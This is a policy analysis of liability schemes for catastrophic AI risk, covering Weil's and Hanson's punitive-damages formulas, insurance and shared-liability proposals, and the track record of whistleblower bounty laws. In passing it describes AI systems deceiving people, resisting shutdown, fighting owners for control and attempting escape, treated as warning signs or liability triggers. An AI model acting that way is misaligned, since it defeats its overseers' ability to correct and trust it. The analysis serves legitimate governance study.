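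Suppose 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would award each patient $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The boundary between insurance and punitive damages would depend on how much coverage insurers will sell. Weil told AXRP that courts should start by setting it low. If a developer showed that it could buy a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would cover harms up to that amount and the punitive charge would cover the risk of anything larger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. It describes larger ones, such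 as a collapse of critical infrastructure, as all but uninsurable by private markets.

### How a court would calculate the charge

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for the punitive damages S that one plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could pay for. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. In the drug trial, each patient suffered 1 percent of the harm and so receives 1 percent of the $2 billion.

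That calculation sets CT equal to the harm the system actually did. The article suggests this estimate even though it defines CT as expected harm. If the drug-trial accident had a 10 percent chance of happening, a developer facing a $2 billion charge would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. If CT is instead the expected harm, it is $1 million, the total charge rises to $20 billion, and the developer expects to pay the full $2 billion. Polinsky and Shavell make the same correction for injurers who sometimes escape liability.

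The last part of the formula compares how closely different injuries are related to the catastrophe. EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If those precautions cut the catastrophic risk by only a tenth, it is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

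Suppose a system does $5 million of harm by deceiving people and another $5 million by miscalculating drug doses, with elasticities of 1 and 0.2. The people it deceived would receive about $1.67 billion of a $2 billion charge, and those harmed by the wrong doses would receive about $0.33 billion. The developer then has more reason to prevent deception, which could also lead to much worse harm. Weil would impose punitive damages only where the precautions a developer would naturally take against the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the catastrophic risk.

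Estimating N is the hardest task. Weil suggests that experts list the ways the system could have caused a catastrophe. For each one, they would use tests to estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. If the first chance were 10 percent and the second 2 percent, the combined risk would be 0.2 percent, as in the drug-trial case. Adding up the expected harms gives a lower bound, because the experts will have missed some possibilities. They would also consider general warning signs, such as a tendency to deceive or to resist being shut down.

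The court would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer decided to train or release the system. An estimate made after the accident would be quite different. The accident shows that the system was faulty, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, since the owner will probably withdraw it. Weil would let experts use the accident to decide which dangers to examine, but not to raise their estimates of how likely those dangers were. On AXRP, he acknowledged that the way a system failed may reveal what its developer should have known.

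### What a near miss would have to cost

A $2 billion precaution would halve the hypothetical developer's 1 percent yearly chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The developer declines it because, with $100 billion of assets, it would save only $0.5 billion a year in expected damages. Suppose its model also has a 10 percent yearly chance of a near miss, and the precaution would halve that too.

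Each extra dollar of damages per near miss makes the precaution worth another five cents a year to the developer. The precaution must be worth another $1.5 billion a year to be worthwhile, so the extra damages must be at least $30 billion per near miss. The developer can pay that amount, although it could not pay for the catastrophe.

Weil's formula gives a larger charge. Victims of the catastrophe could not collect $900 billion of their losses, so N is $9 billion a year without the precaution. Near misses happen one year in ten, so the charge for each has to be $90 billion. The developer's expected yearly cost is then $10 billion without the precaution and $7 billion with it, the same as if it could pay for the catastrophe in full. The developer would also give up any model that earned less than $7 billion a year. A $30 billion charge is enough to make the developer take the precaution,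 but leaves it willing to run a model that earns just over $4 billion a year. However, a developer that has just paid $90 billion has only $10 billion left to lose, and may be less careful with its next model.

| Yearly chance of a near miss, without and with the precaution | Extra damages per near miss | Yearly saving from the precaution | Takes the $2 billion precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5% | None | $0.5 billion | No |
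| 10%, 5% | $30 billion | $2 billion | Breaks even |
| 10%, 5% | $90 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| 1%, 0.5% | $100 billion, all it owns | $1 billion | No |
| 10%, 10% | $30 billion | $0.5 billion | No |

If near misses are as rare as catastrophes, as in the fourth row, the charge would have to be $300 billion, which the developer can't pay. For a developer with $100 billion of assets and a precaution that halves both risks, the scheme works only if the yearly chance of a near miss is at least 3 percent.

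Weil's rule of thumb in *Your AI Breaks It?* is that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With only ten, he expects punitive damages to do little about the most extreme risks. The example has ten near misses per catastrophe, which is just enough to cover a trillion-dollar harm if the developer can pay $100 billion for each near miss. Covering human extinction would require 820,000 near misses, if the lives lost are valued as in *Extinction Bounties*.

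In the last row, the precaution has no effect on near misses, so under a flat charge the developer pays the same with or without it. Weil's formula does better in principle, because the charge depends on N. If the court could see that the precaution had halved the catastrophic risk, it would halve the charge. The link between near misses and the catastrophe therefore matters most when courts can't measure the catastrophic risk well, which is likely.

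A flat charge can also encourage the wrong precaution. Suppose a $1 billion filter would halve near misses without affecting the catastrophic risk. With a $30 billion charge, the filter saves $1.5 billion a year, so the developer buys it and skips the precaution that would reduce the catastrophic risk. Weil's formula counters this by raising the charge as near misses become rarer, but the charge can't exceed what the developer owns. A developer that eliminated near misses would never pay the charge.

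Weil acknowledges both problems but sees no strong reason to expect either. On AXRP, he said that a successful rule might never have to be applied, because companies need only expect a near miss to be likely. He also suggested that near misses might be common, because an AI system may have only a narrow goal and so not try to avoid being caught, or it may try to escape control and fail. If near misses turn out to be unlikely, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new drugs.

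### Hanson's formula

Robin Hanson made a similar proposal before Weil did. In *Foom Liability*, he considers a scenario in which an AI system set to improve itself does so with great speed (the "foom"), changes its values along the way and kills everyone. The scenario requires many things to go wrong together, so he expects many more incidents in which only some of them do. He would make owners strictly liable for these incidents, require insurance, and set total damages at

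D = (M + H)F^N

H is the harm to the victims. The law would set M, an amount above zero, and F, a multiplier above 1. N, which differs from Weil's N, is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm.

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
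- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owners.

Suppose M is $1 billion, F is 2, and an AI agent does $0.2 billion of harm. If four conditions contributed, damages are $1.2 billion multiplied by 16, or $19.2 billion. The hypothetical developer would still decline its precaution, because halving a 10 percent chance of paying those damages saves only $0.96 billion a year in expected costs. If a fifth condition contributed, damages would double to $38.4 billion and the developer would take the precaution. Whether the rule works could therefore depend on a single disputed finding, such as whether the owner's monitoring was negligent.

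Hanson's formula is easier to apply than Weil's because nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Hanson wanted a policy that would cost little if the danger proved small, and he hoped people who disagreed about the danger could bargain over M and F. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for arguing that AI will probably kill everyone, said he could see the scheme "actually helping" if countries enforced it worldwide.

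But the formula can produce absurdly high damages for small harms. The Australian AI that allegedly broke into a gym's booking software was acting as an agent and could presumably do many kinds of task. If a court also counted the customer's place in the class as stolen property, damages with these values of M and F would be $8 billion. A much lower M would avoid this, but would also reduce damages for a close call that happened to hurt few people.

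Weil told AXRP that the formula seemed fairly arbitrary. It gives every condition equal weight, and many are matters of degree, so juries would still have plenty of discretion. He would welcome a simpler formula that approximated his own and thought a legislature could write one into a statute.

The two schemes also differ in who receives the money. In Weil's example, each patient collects 200 times their loss, which gives people a reason to seek out or exaggerate injuries. Hanson later added that victims should receive little more than their actual harm, and the rest should go to a much more diffuse recipient.

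### Putting more money behind each developer

Peter McCluskey, who writes about AI risk, would apply Hanson's idea mainly by requiring the most ambitious AI laboratories worldwide to insure against something like $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He guesses this would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive. That may still be useful, because he worries most about laboratories that are overconfident about extinction but would respond sensibly to the cost of a medium-sized accident.

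McCluskey gives his own proposal about a 5 percent chance of producing an important safety benefit, which he considers a lot given the danger. He thinks the most likely outcome is a leaky ban, in which laboratories postpone some risky training while clever start-ups find ways around the definition of insurable research.

If only catastrophes triggered payment, requiring the hypothetical developer to carry $100 billion of insurance on top of its own assets would raise the saving from the precaution to only $1 billion a year. The requirement would have more effect if combined with a near-miss charge. A start-up with $5 billion couldn't pay $30 billion after a near miss, but an insurer might, if the law allowed insurance against such damages. The $30 billion is close to the limit of what private insurers could bear, which is far below a trillion dollars.

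*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes strict but capped liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", borrowing from nuclear power. Only the developer would be liable, so other companies would not need separate cover for the same accident, and insurers could commit more money to the industry. The law would set the cap well above what the developer could pay itself and require it to insure the difference. But the hypothetical developer would still skip the precaution unless the cap were at least $400 billion, which is more than private insurers could cover.

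Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because a liability cap leaves the public to bear the worst losses. He thinks that may be tolerable for nuclear plants, which regulators know how to make safe. No regulator can yet write rules that would make very capable AI safe.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. American states use a similar arrangement, called a guaranty association, when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

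Suppose five developers are identical to the one in the example, and each can lose up to $100 billion. A developer that takes the precaution alone still saves only $0.5 billion a year, because its own maximum loss hasn't changed, but it also saves its four rivals a combined $2 billion a year. If all five agreed to take the precaution, each would spend $2 billion and save $2.5 billion. With three developers, each would save only $1.5 billion, so the agreement would not be worth making.

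Shared liability therefore works only if rivals can agree on precautions and check that everyone takes them. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, commission audits and perhaps form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. He would add an antitrust exemption to remove doubt that this cooperation is legal. Persuading companies to open their laboratories to competitors would be harder. His suggested measures of riskiness also reflect a company's size more than its care, so a developer that took a precaution might owe the same share as before.

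A developer might also become less careful if it expected rivals to pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is to make the developer spend everything it has before its rivals owe anything. He worries that this could bankrupt a company close to a safety breakthrough, so he also considers having rivals pay sooner, with their money treated as a loan. Any remaining carelessness would give rivals more reason to watch one another.

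### Private oversight in exchange for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes reducing developers' liability instead. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm caused by users who misused its models. California's SB 813, as introduced, had a similar design.

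The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or a model that escaped during the developer's own testing. The private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards. The commission could also revoke the licence of a private body that overlooked violations, and every developer that body had certified would then lose protection. Ball hopes this would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body.

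Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company over a criminal's call, and he thinks that holding a developer liable for everything people do with machine intelligence would be as unreasonable as allowing such suits. He adds that plaintiffs tend to sue the richest company involved rather than the guiltiest, and that only about half of the compensation awarded in tort cases reaches victims. But an AI model, unlike a telephone, can write a computer worm on request. Its developer can train it to refuse such requests and monitor how people use it, and so has more control over misuse than a phone company has.

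Because the scheme is voluntary, developers will join only if the protection is worth more than the standards cost, so a private body can demand less when the threat of liability is weaker. Suppose all the catastrophic risk in the example comes from misuse. A developer that stays outside the scheme and skips the precaution expects to pay $1 billion a year in damages. If the private body required the $2 billion precaution, joining would make sense only if certification brought at least another $1 billion a year, through fewer ordinary lawsuits or a better reputation with customers.

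Ball would accept a version that protects developers only when an incident does less than, say, $500 million of property damage. This would keep them liable for the largest misuse disasters, which Illinois SB 3444 would not have done. But it would also remove liability for most near misses involving misuse, the cases in which Weil wants developers to pay most.

### Should liability lead or fill gaps?

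Van der Merwe and colleagues think liability should support regulation, and fill the gap until regulation exists. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. In his 2024 article, written as a reply, Weil argues for making liability the main policy and using others where it fails.

Both sides accept that ordinary damages can't deter the largest catastrophes. Van der Merwe and colleagues would require precautions in advance, while Weil would add a charge for near misses. Weil argues that rules are good at enforcing established safety practices but poor at making companies look for new ones. A developer that expects to pay for the risk it creates has a reason to invent a cheaper precaution, or to wait six months for better tools.

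Van der Merwe and colleagues see similar advantages in liability. A court can judge each case after the event without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one regulator. But they worry that the companies most eager to release models will be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Damages have little effect on a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe. Weil answers that the insurance requirement addresses this problem, because an insurer that accepted the developer's optimism would lose money.

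Weil's insurance requirement considerably narrows his disagreement with van der Merwe and colleagues. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could not release the model without the required insurance. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. But it still leaves the choice of precautions to the developer and its insurer, whereas van der Merwe and colleagues want some precautions to be compulsory whatever the developer thinks of the risk.

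Van der Merwe and colleagues also disagree with Weil about strict liability. They fear that it could discourage work whose benefits go largely to the public. Weil would rather subsidise those benefits directly than let developers impose risks on strangers.

Weil concedes that liability does little to restrain governments and that private companies may be unable to keep out a foreign state's hackers, so he accepts some security rules and government help. He also concedes that liability fails when the causal chain is too long. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI then released a dangerous system while rushing to stay ahead, no court would hold Meta liable. He accepts that this gap may justify direct regulation of open models.

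### Hidden evidence, legal limits and juries

A large charge for near misses gives developers a reason to hide them. If only half were discovered, the minimum charge in the example would double to $60 billion. Developers may also avoid studying their own risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures require such research, count it as evidence of care, or use strict liability for certain risks so that plaintiffs do not have to prove negligence.

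Under Weil's scheme, strict liability only partly solves the problem, because the punitive charge depends on how large a risk the developer should have seen. An internal memo that put the risk at 1 percent could cost the company billions. The charge also takes into account information the developer reasonably should have had, so deliberate ignorance would not be a complete defence. But a jury can't easily work out what a test would have shown if nobody ran it, so a legal duty to test and keep records still seems necessary.

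The malice requirement and the constitutional limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would also be obstacles. In the drug-trial case, that ratio is 200 to 1. If a near miss did $200 million of harm, the $30 billion charge would be 150 times the compensation. A limit of ten times the compensation would allow only $2 billion, which would add $0.1 billion a year to the value of the precaution.

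Weil replies that state courts have the power to drop the malice requirement, but he told AXRP that they probably wouldn't follow his advice, since they hadn't followed Polinsky and Shavell's. He is more hopeful about legislation. A state statute could remove the malice requirement and give companies clear warning of the charge, which might satisfy the constitutional concern about fair notice. This argument is reasonable, but the courts have not tested it on awards of this size.

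Juries would also have to choose between experts whose estimates differ widely. If the developer's expert put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 and the plaintiff's put it at one in 100, the charge in the example could be $0.9 billion or $90 billion. Weil argues that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury has the advantage of deciding after the system has failed in a revealing way. But a regulator's task is easier in one respect. A jury has to put a dollar value on the whole risk, while a regulator can justify the $2 billion precaution by concluding only that it cuts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by at least 0.2 percentage points.

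Weil's proposal can work even if individual juries are inaccurate, because developers respond to the average award they expect. If one jury in three awarded $90 billion and the other two awarded nothing, the average would still be $30 billion. A consistent bias toward low awards would do more damage, and it could arise because developers can afford excellent experts. If only one jury in ten accepted the higher estimate, the average award would fall to about $10 billion and the developer would skip the precaution.

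## The record of bounty statutes

No court has yet awarded damages on Weil's formula or Hanson's, so the case for both rests on theoretical models. There is more evidence on bounties, because legislatures have paid people for centuries to expose lawbreakers, and American agencies publish yearly figures on what they recover and pay out. Most of that money comes from fraud cases. A few programmes cover pollution and unsafe products, which have more in common with AI risk, but researchers know much less about how well those work.

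### Fraud against the government

Congress passed the False Claims Act during the Civil War to target dishonest defence contractors, and greatly strengthened it in 1986. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

Suppose a nurse discovers that her hospital has billed Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, $10 million for operations it never performed. She files a complaint in federal court under seal, so only the government receives a copy and the hospital isn't told. The seal lasts 60 days, and a judge can extend it for good cause while the Justice Department investigates. If the department joins the case, it takes over, and the nurse receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds, according to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims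 Act* (2025). If the department declines, she can continue alone for 25 to 30 percent. On triple damages of $30 million, her share would be between $4.5 million and $7.5 million if the department joined, and between $7.5 million and $9 million if it declined.

The government can still end a case it declined to join. Brook Jackson worked for a company that ran trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and she sued over the trials' scientific integrity. The government stayed out at first, then stepped in and asked the court to dismiss her suit. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with federal health policy and would be burdensome to litigate. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026, in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett 2026), and also rejected her separate claim that her employer had retaliated against her. An engineer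 who accused a developer of faking safety tests on a model sold to the government could lose her case in the same way if the government wanted to keep using the model.

Private plaintiffs filed 31 qui tam suits in 1987, according to the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*. They filed 980 in fiscal year 2024 and a record 1,297 in fiscal year 2025, when the government opened 401 investigations of its own. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* attributes more than $5.3 billion of the year's settlements and judgments to qui tam suits.

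That total overstates what the government has received. About $2.8 billion of it comes from three verdicts that the defendants have appealed, according to Mondaq's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion In Fiscal Year 2025*. Informants received just over $330 million, according to D'Agostino (2026) in *Department Of Justice Announces Record Breaking Year For False Claim Act Cases*. The minimum share of 15 percent would be about $800 million on $5.3 billion, so a large part of the money, including the informants' share, has probably not been paid yet.

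Mondaq reports that in health care, suits the government declined to join brought in $2.27 billion in 2025, slightly more than those it joined. But about $1.6 billion of that comes from a single judgment against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, one of the three judgments on appeal.

Cases are also slow. Holland & Knight's *Government Contracts Enforcement* notes that a year's recoveries usually come from suits filed several years earlier. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued in 2019, accusing her employer and several insurers of exaggerating patients' illnesses to Medicare. Her case still had no final judgment in late 2026.

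Informants no longer need to be insiders, and some use AI to search public data for suspicious billing. Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reports that experts see a surge in complaints, some potentially false. The Justice Department has responded by encouraging its lawyers to dismiss more suits, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026). Defendants can now ask the department to end a case. This gives some protection against weak claims but also restores the official discretion that Hanson wanted bounty hunters to remove.

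### Tips about securities fraud

The Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblower awards since 2010. If the case that follows a tip ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice and the informant has 90 days to claim an award. Staff make a preliminary decision, and the Commission issues a final order.

To qualify for an SEC award, an informant must have volunteered original information that led to the successful case. The award is 10 to 30 percent of what the SEC collects and comes from a fund financed by violators' payments. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes one informant who saved staff a great deal of time but received nothing when the award was made, because the SEC had not yet collected anything.

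| Fiscal year | Tips | SEC enforcement actions | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 784 | About $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,000 | 583 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 456 | About $60 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 348 | About $158 million |

These figures come from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. Award totals vary widely partly because a few payments are very large. One informant received $279 million in 2023, almost half of that year's total. Paying for information does not give an agency the staff or the will to use it. Tips rose by 44 percent over the period while enforcement actions fell by 56 percent, which is more worrying than the swings in awards.

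Very few tips earn an award. According to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), the SEC made 65 individual awards in 2026, or about one for every 400 tips it received. The comparison is rough because most awards are for tips from earlier years and a few people send tips in bulk. In 2025, two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips. Without those, there was about one award for every 310 tips that year.

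Most people who get as far as claiming an award are still denied one. In 2025 the SEC turned down 275 claimants and paid 48. It then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* on the Whistleblowers Blog, an advocacy outlet. Awards recovered later in the year. An employee deciding whether to risk her career therefore can't rely much on the advertised 30 percent.

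The SEC can address some of the problems in the economic models. It can reduce an award if the informant waited for the fraud to grow or took part in it. In 2025 it cut eight awards for unreasonable delay and four because the informant had joined in the misconduct or profited from it. It can also pay more to people who first used their company's internal reporting system, and it can bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims, as it did with five people in 2025.

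### Do the payments expose or deter fraud?

Recoveries alone can't show what a bounty achieves, because the authorities might have found some of the same frauds anyway. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

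They then compared health care with other industries. Health care companies take so much federal money that their employees can often bring qui tam suits, while most other employees cannot. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere. Dyck and his co-authors found no sign that the larger rewards had produced more frivolous suits.

A gap that wide suggests that money matters. But health care differs from other industries in many ways, and nurses and doctors may report fraud out of a professional duty that a sales manager does not feel. The sample also contains only frauds that somebody exposed.

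These percentages are employees' shares of exposed frauds, not detection probabilities. If employees account for 14 of every 100 exposed frauds, other people account for 86. For the employees' share to reach 41 percent while others still expose 86, the total has to rise to about 146. So even if the bounty explained the whole gap and displaced no other source, it would raise detection by about 46 percent. In the running example, a developer facing a $10 billion fine takes the precaution only if the detection probability is at least 15 percent. A 46 percent increase would raise a 10 percent probability to 14.6 percent, which is still slightly too low. The effect could be bigger at an AI company, where journalists, auditors and short sellers see much less of what goes on.

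*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, by the same three economists, examines how much fraud stays hidden. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. By comparing frauds found at those companies with frauds found elsewhere, the paper estimates that only about a third normally come to light. The true share is lower if some frauds at Andersen's former clients stayed hidden even then. No event has yet put every AI laboratory under similar scrutiny at once.

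In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Jetson Leder-Luis estimates the deterrent effect of four successful qui tam cases about Medicare. He examined spending on the disputed kind of care before and after each case, and used other kinds of care that the suits did not affect to estimate what spending would otherwise have been. The four cases produced $1.9 billion in settlements and, by his estimate, saved Medicare another $18.9 billion by discouraging similar claims. The public cost of handling all the suits filed in 2018 was less than $108.5 million.

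That is about ten dollars saved for each dollar of settlement, but four large, successful cases are not typical of the thousand or more filed each year. The method can also attribute savings to a lawsuit when they came from something else, such as a change in Medicare's payment rules at about the same time. It also depends on detailed spending records that show bad behaviour declining month by month, and nobody has such records for catastrophic risk.

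Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, examined the 2010 law that created the SEC's whistleblower awards. Some companies already faced a similar threat from whistleblowers because their shareholders included pension funds from states with their own false claims laws. The new law changed less for these companies, so Berger and Lee used them as a comparison group. Accounting fraud fell by roughly 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies relative to that group.

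This design is better suited to isolating the law's effect than a comparison between industries, but it still assumes that the many other financial reforms of 2010 affected both groups alike. The law also protected informants from retaliation, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from the money. Experiments are better suited to that question.

### Ships and oil records

The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships is perhaps the most useful precedent for AI. Oily water collects in ships' bilges, and crews must filter it before pumping it into the sea and must log each discharge in an oil record book. Filtering takes time and money, so some engineers fit a bypass, called a "magic pipe", and dump the oily water unfiltered.

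Most dumping happens far from shore, where American prosecutors often have no jurisdiction over a foreign ship and no way to measure the spill, so they instead charge the company with bringing a false record book into an American port. A court can give up to half of the fine to whoever supplied the information that led to the conviction. The informants are usually junior members of the engine-room crew with photographs or videos of the pipe used for the dumping. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, found that informants helped in about three-quarters of the successful prosecutions it examined.

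In 2013 a newly hired engineer on the *Caribbean Princess* found a magic pipe, photographed it, reported it to the British authorities and left the ship at Southampton. The ship's owner, Princess Cruise Lines, pleaded guilty in 2016 and paid $40 million, then the largest penalty for deliberate pollution from a ship. The engineer received about $1 million.

But in 2019 Princess and its parent, Carnival, admitted breaking the terms of their probation, including by dumping plastic mixed with food waste and falsifying records, and paid another $20 million. No reliable count of illegal discharges exists, so it is unclear whether the awards have reduced them across the industry. The programme's clearest achievement is making an almost invisible offence provable, by punishing the false record rather than the discharge.

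### A defective engine

A 2015 law lets the federal road safety agency pay informants from the car industry 10 to 30 percent of what it collects if sanctions exceed $1 million. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, flew to Washington with internal documents in 2016, and Hyundai then fired him. The documents indicated that the company had been too slow to recall cars whose engines could seize up or catch fire.

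In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia settled with the agency over late recalls and inaccurate reports, so no court ruled on whether they had broken the law. The settlements totalled $210 million, but only $81 million was due in cash at once. The companies had to spend part of the rest on safety and would owe the remainder only if they broke the agreements. In 2021 Kim received just over $24 million, the maximum award of 30 percent of the cash.

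The recalls covered about 1.6 million cars, so the case surely prevented some fires, but it did not end the problem. A month after Kim's award, the agency widened an investigation into engine fires to about three million Hyundai and Kia vehicles, partly to find out whether the earlier recalls had worked.

Kim's position resembles that of an AI engineer who learns that her employer is hiding a dangerous flaw. In his case, though, engines had already failed on the road, and regulators could check his documents against repair records and drivers' complaints. A dangerous flaw in an AI model may produce no such evidence before the first disaster. Kim also waited five years for his reward, and the agency did not finish writing the programme's rules until December 2024.

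### Proposition 65

California voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state links to cancer or reproductive harm. A private citizen can enforce the law by giving 60 days' notice and then suing, unless a public prosecutor takes up the case. The penalty is up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and the plaintiff keeps a quarter of it.

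The plaintiffs are mostly a small group of organisations and law firms that buy products and send them to a laboratory. They have to show that a product exposes people to a listed chemical without a warning. The business then has to prove that the exposure is too small to matter, which requires expensive expert evidence, so many businesses prefer to settle. According to the state attorney general's figures, lawyers' fees and costs have typically taken around three-quarters of the settlement money in recent years, so the legal fees are a bigger attraction than the bounty.

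A lawsuit over coffee shows how this can go wrong. One plaintiff sued Starbucks and dozens of other companies because roasting coffee beans creates acrylamide, a listed chemical. In 2018 a judge ruled that the companies had to post cancer warnings. State regulators did not think coffee posed a significant cancer risk, and they exempted it in 2019, nine years into the case. Since 2002 plaintiffs in warning cases have had to certify that they consulted an expert before suing, but thousands of notices still go out every year.

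Yet Proposition 65 may have reduced exposure to toxic chemicals. Many manufacturers would rather change a product than print a cancer warning on it. Knox and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States following Enactment of California's Proposition 65*, studied chemicals in Americans' blood and urine before and after California listed them. Levels generally fell, both in California and across the country. Companies often sell the same product everywhere, which could explain the national decline, but federal rules or changes in fashion could also explain it. Levels of some unlisted substitutes rose. An AI developer could respond similarly to a rule about one named risk by switching to a method the rule does not mention.

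### Idling trucks

New York City's payments for residents' videos of idling trucks work well for collecting evidence, but it is unclear whether they have made the air cleaner. Complaints increase when more people film, so their number can't show whether drivers idle less, and nobody appears to have compared similar streets with and without regular reporters. Paying per video also gives people a reason to film where trucks idle most often, even if the exhaust does more harm elsewhere, such as outside a school.

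### Why Britain abolished its informers

English statutes once let anyone sue for a penalty and keep some or all of it. Informers who sued were rarely popular. Under the Gin Act of 1736, an informer earned £5 for exposing an unlicensed seller. Crowds attacked informers in the street and killed some of them. Parliament repealed the Act in 1743.

Many similar statutes survived long after the authorities had stopped caring about them. A law of 1780 still forbade charging for entertainment on Sundays, and in 1931 Millie Orpen, a solicitor's clerk, won £5,000 from a London cinema company that had done so. Parliament soon let local authorities license Sunday films, but informers continued to sue other businesses. The Common Informers Act 1951 ended such suits under dozens of old laws.

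Bounties failed in Britain when they were used to enforce rules that most people no longer supported. Any AI statute that names a technical threshold and then goes years without an update runs the same risk. Britain still uses rewards in some areas, and in November 2025 its tax authority began offering informants 15 to 30 percent of the tax it recovers in large cases. Officials decide which of these cases to bring, so an informant can't revive an obsolete law by herself.

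### Texas Senate Bill 8

In 2021 Texas banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy and left enforcement entirely to private lawsuits. Almost anyone could sue a person who performed or assisted an illegal abortion and collect at least $10,000 plus legal costs. Defendants who won could not recover their own legal costs. Because no state official enforced the ban, clinics had almost no one they could sue to block it in advance, and the US Supreme Court let it remain in force.

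Researchers at the University of Texas counted 2,164 abortions at Texas clinics in September 2021, the first month of the law, compared with 4,313 a year earlier. About 1,400 Texans a month then travelled to clinics in nearby states. Hardly anyone sued. A San Antonio doctor, Alan Braid, announced that he had broken the law to test it, and in 2022 a state judge dismissed a claim against him because the plaintiff had suffered no injury.

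Bounties can therefore deter conduct without any hunter collecting one. The Texas clinics were few, easy to identify and open to unlimited claims, much as frontier developers would be. Their response qualifies Polinsky's prediction that hunters will disappear once everyone obeys, because the threat of a suit was enough to deter them for a time. But an AI laboratory can hide a skipped safety test much more easily than the clinics could hide what they did.

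The dispute over the law was partly about abortion and partly about enforcement through private suits. Critics objected that a state could use such suits to discourage conduct that the Constitution then protected, while keeping its own officials out of court. California soon copied the method to target illegal firearms. The critics' objection would apply less to an AI bounty if an agency could also enforce the rule, since a developer could then sue the agency to challenge the rule's validity.

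### Is qui tam constitutional?

The legal challenge to the False Claims Act concerns whether private people may sue in the federal government's name, as they do in qui tam suits. Article II of the Constitution gives executive power to the President and sets out how the government must appoint its officers. In a 2023 dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas said that qui tam suits inhabit a "constitutional Twilight Zone". In September 2024, a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, dismissed Clarissa Zafirov's case under Article II. The judge reasoned that Zafirov was acting as an officer without having been appointed, because she had chosen whom to sue and what to argue on the government's behalf.

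The federal appeals court for the region reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. The National Law Review's *Qui Tam Survives* (2026) explains that an officer must hold a continuing position. A qui tam plaintiff's role lasts for one case, she earns money only if she wins, and she loses only her share if she stops. *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered* (Chenery, 2026) reports that every other federal appeals court to consider the question has agreed.

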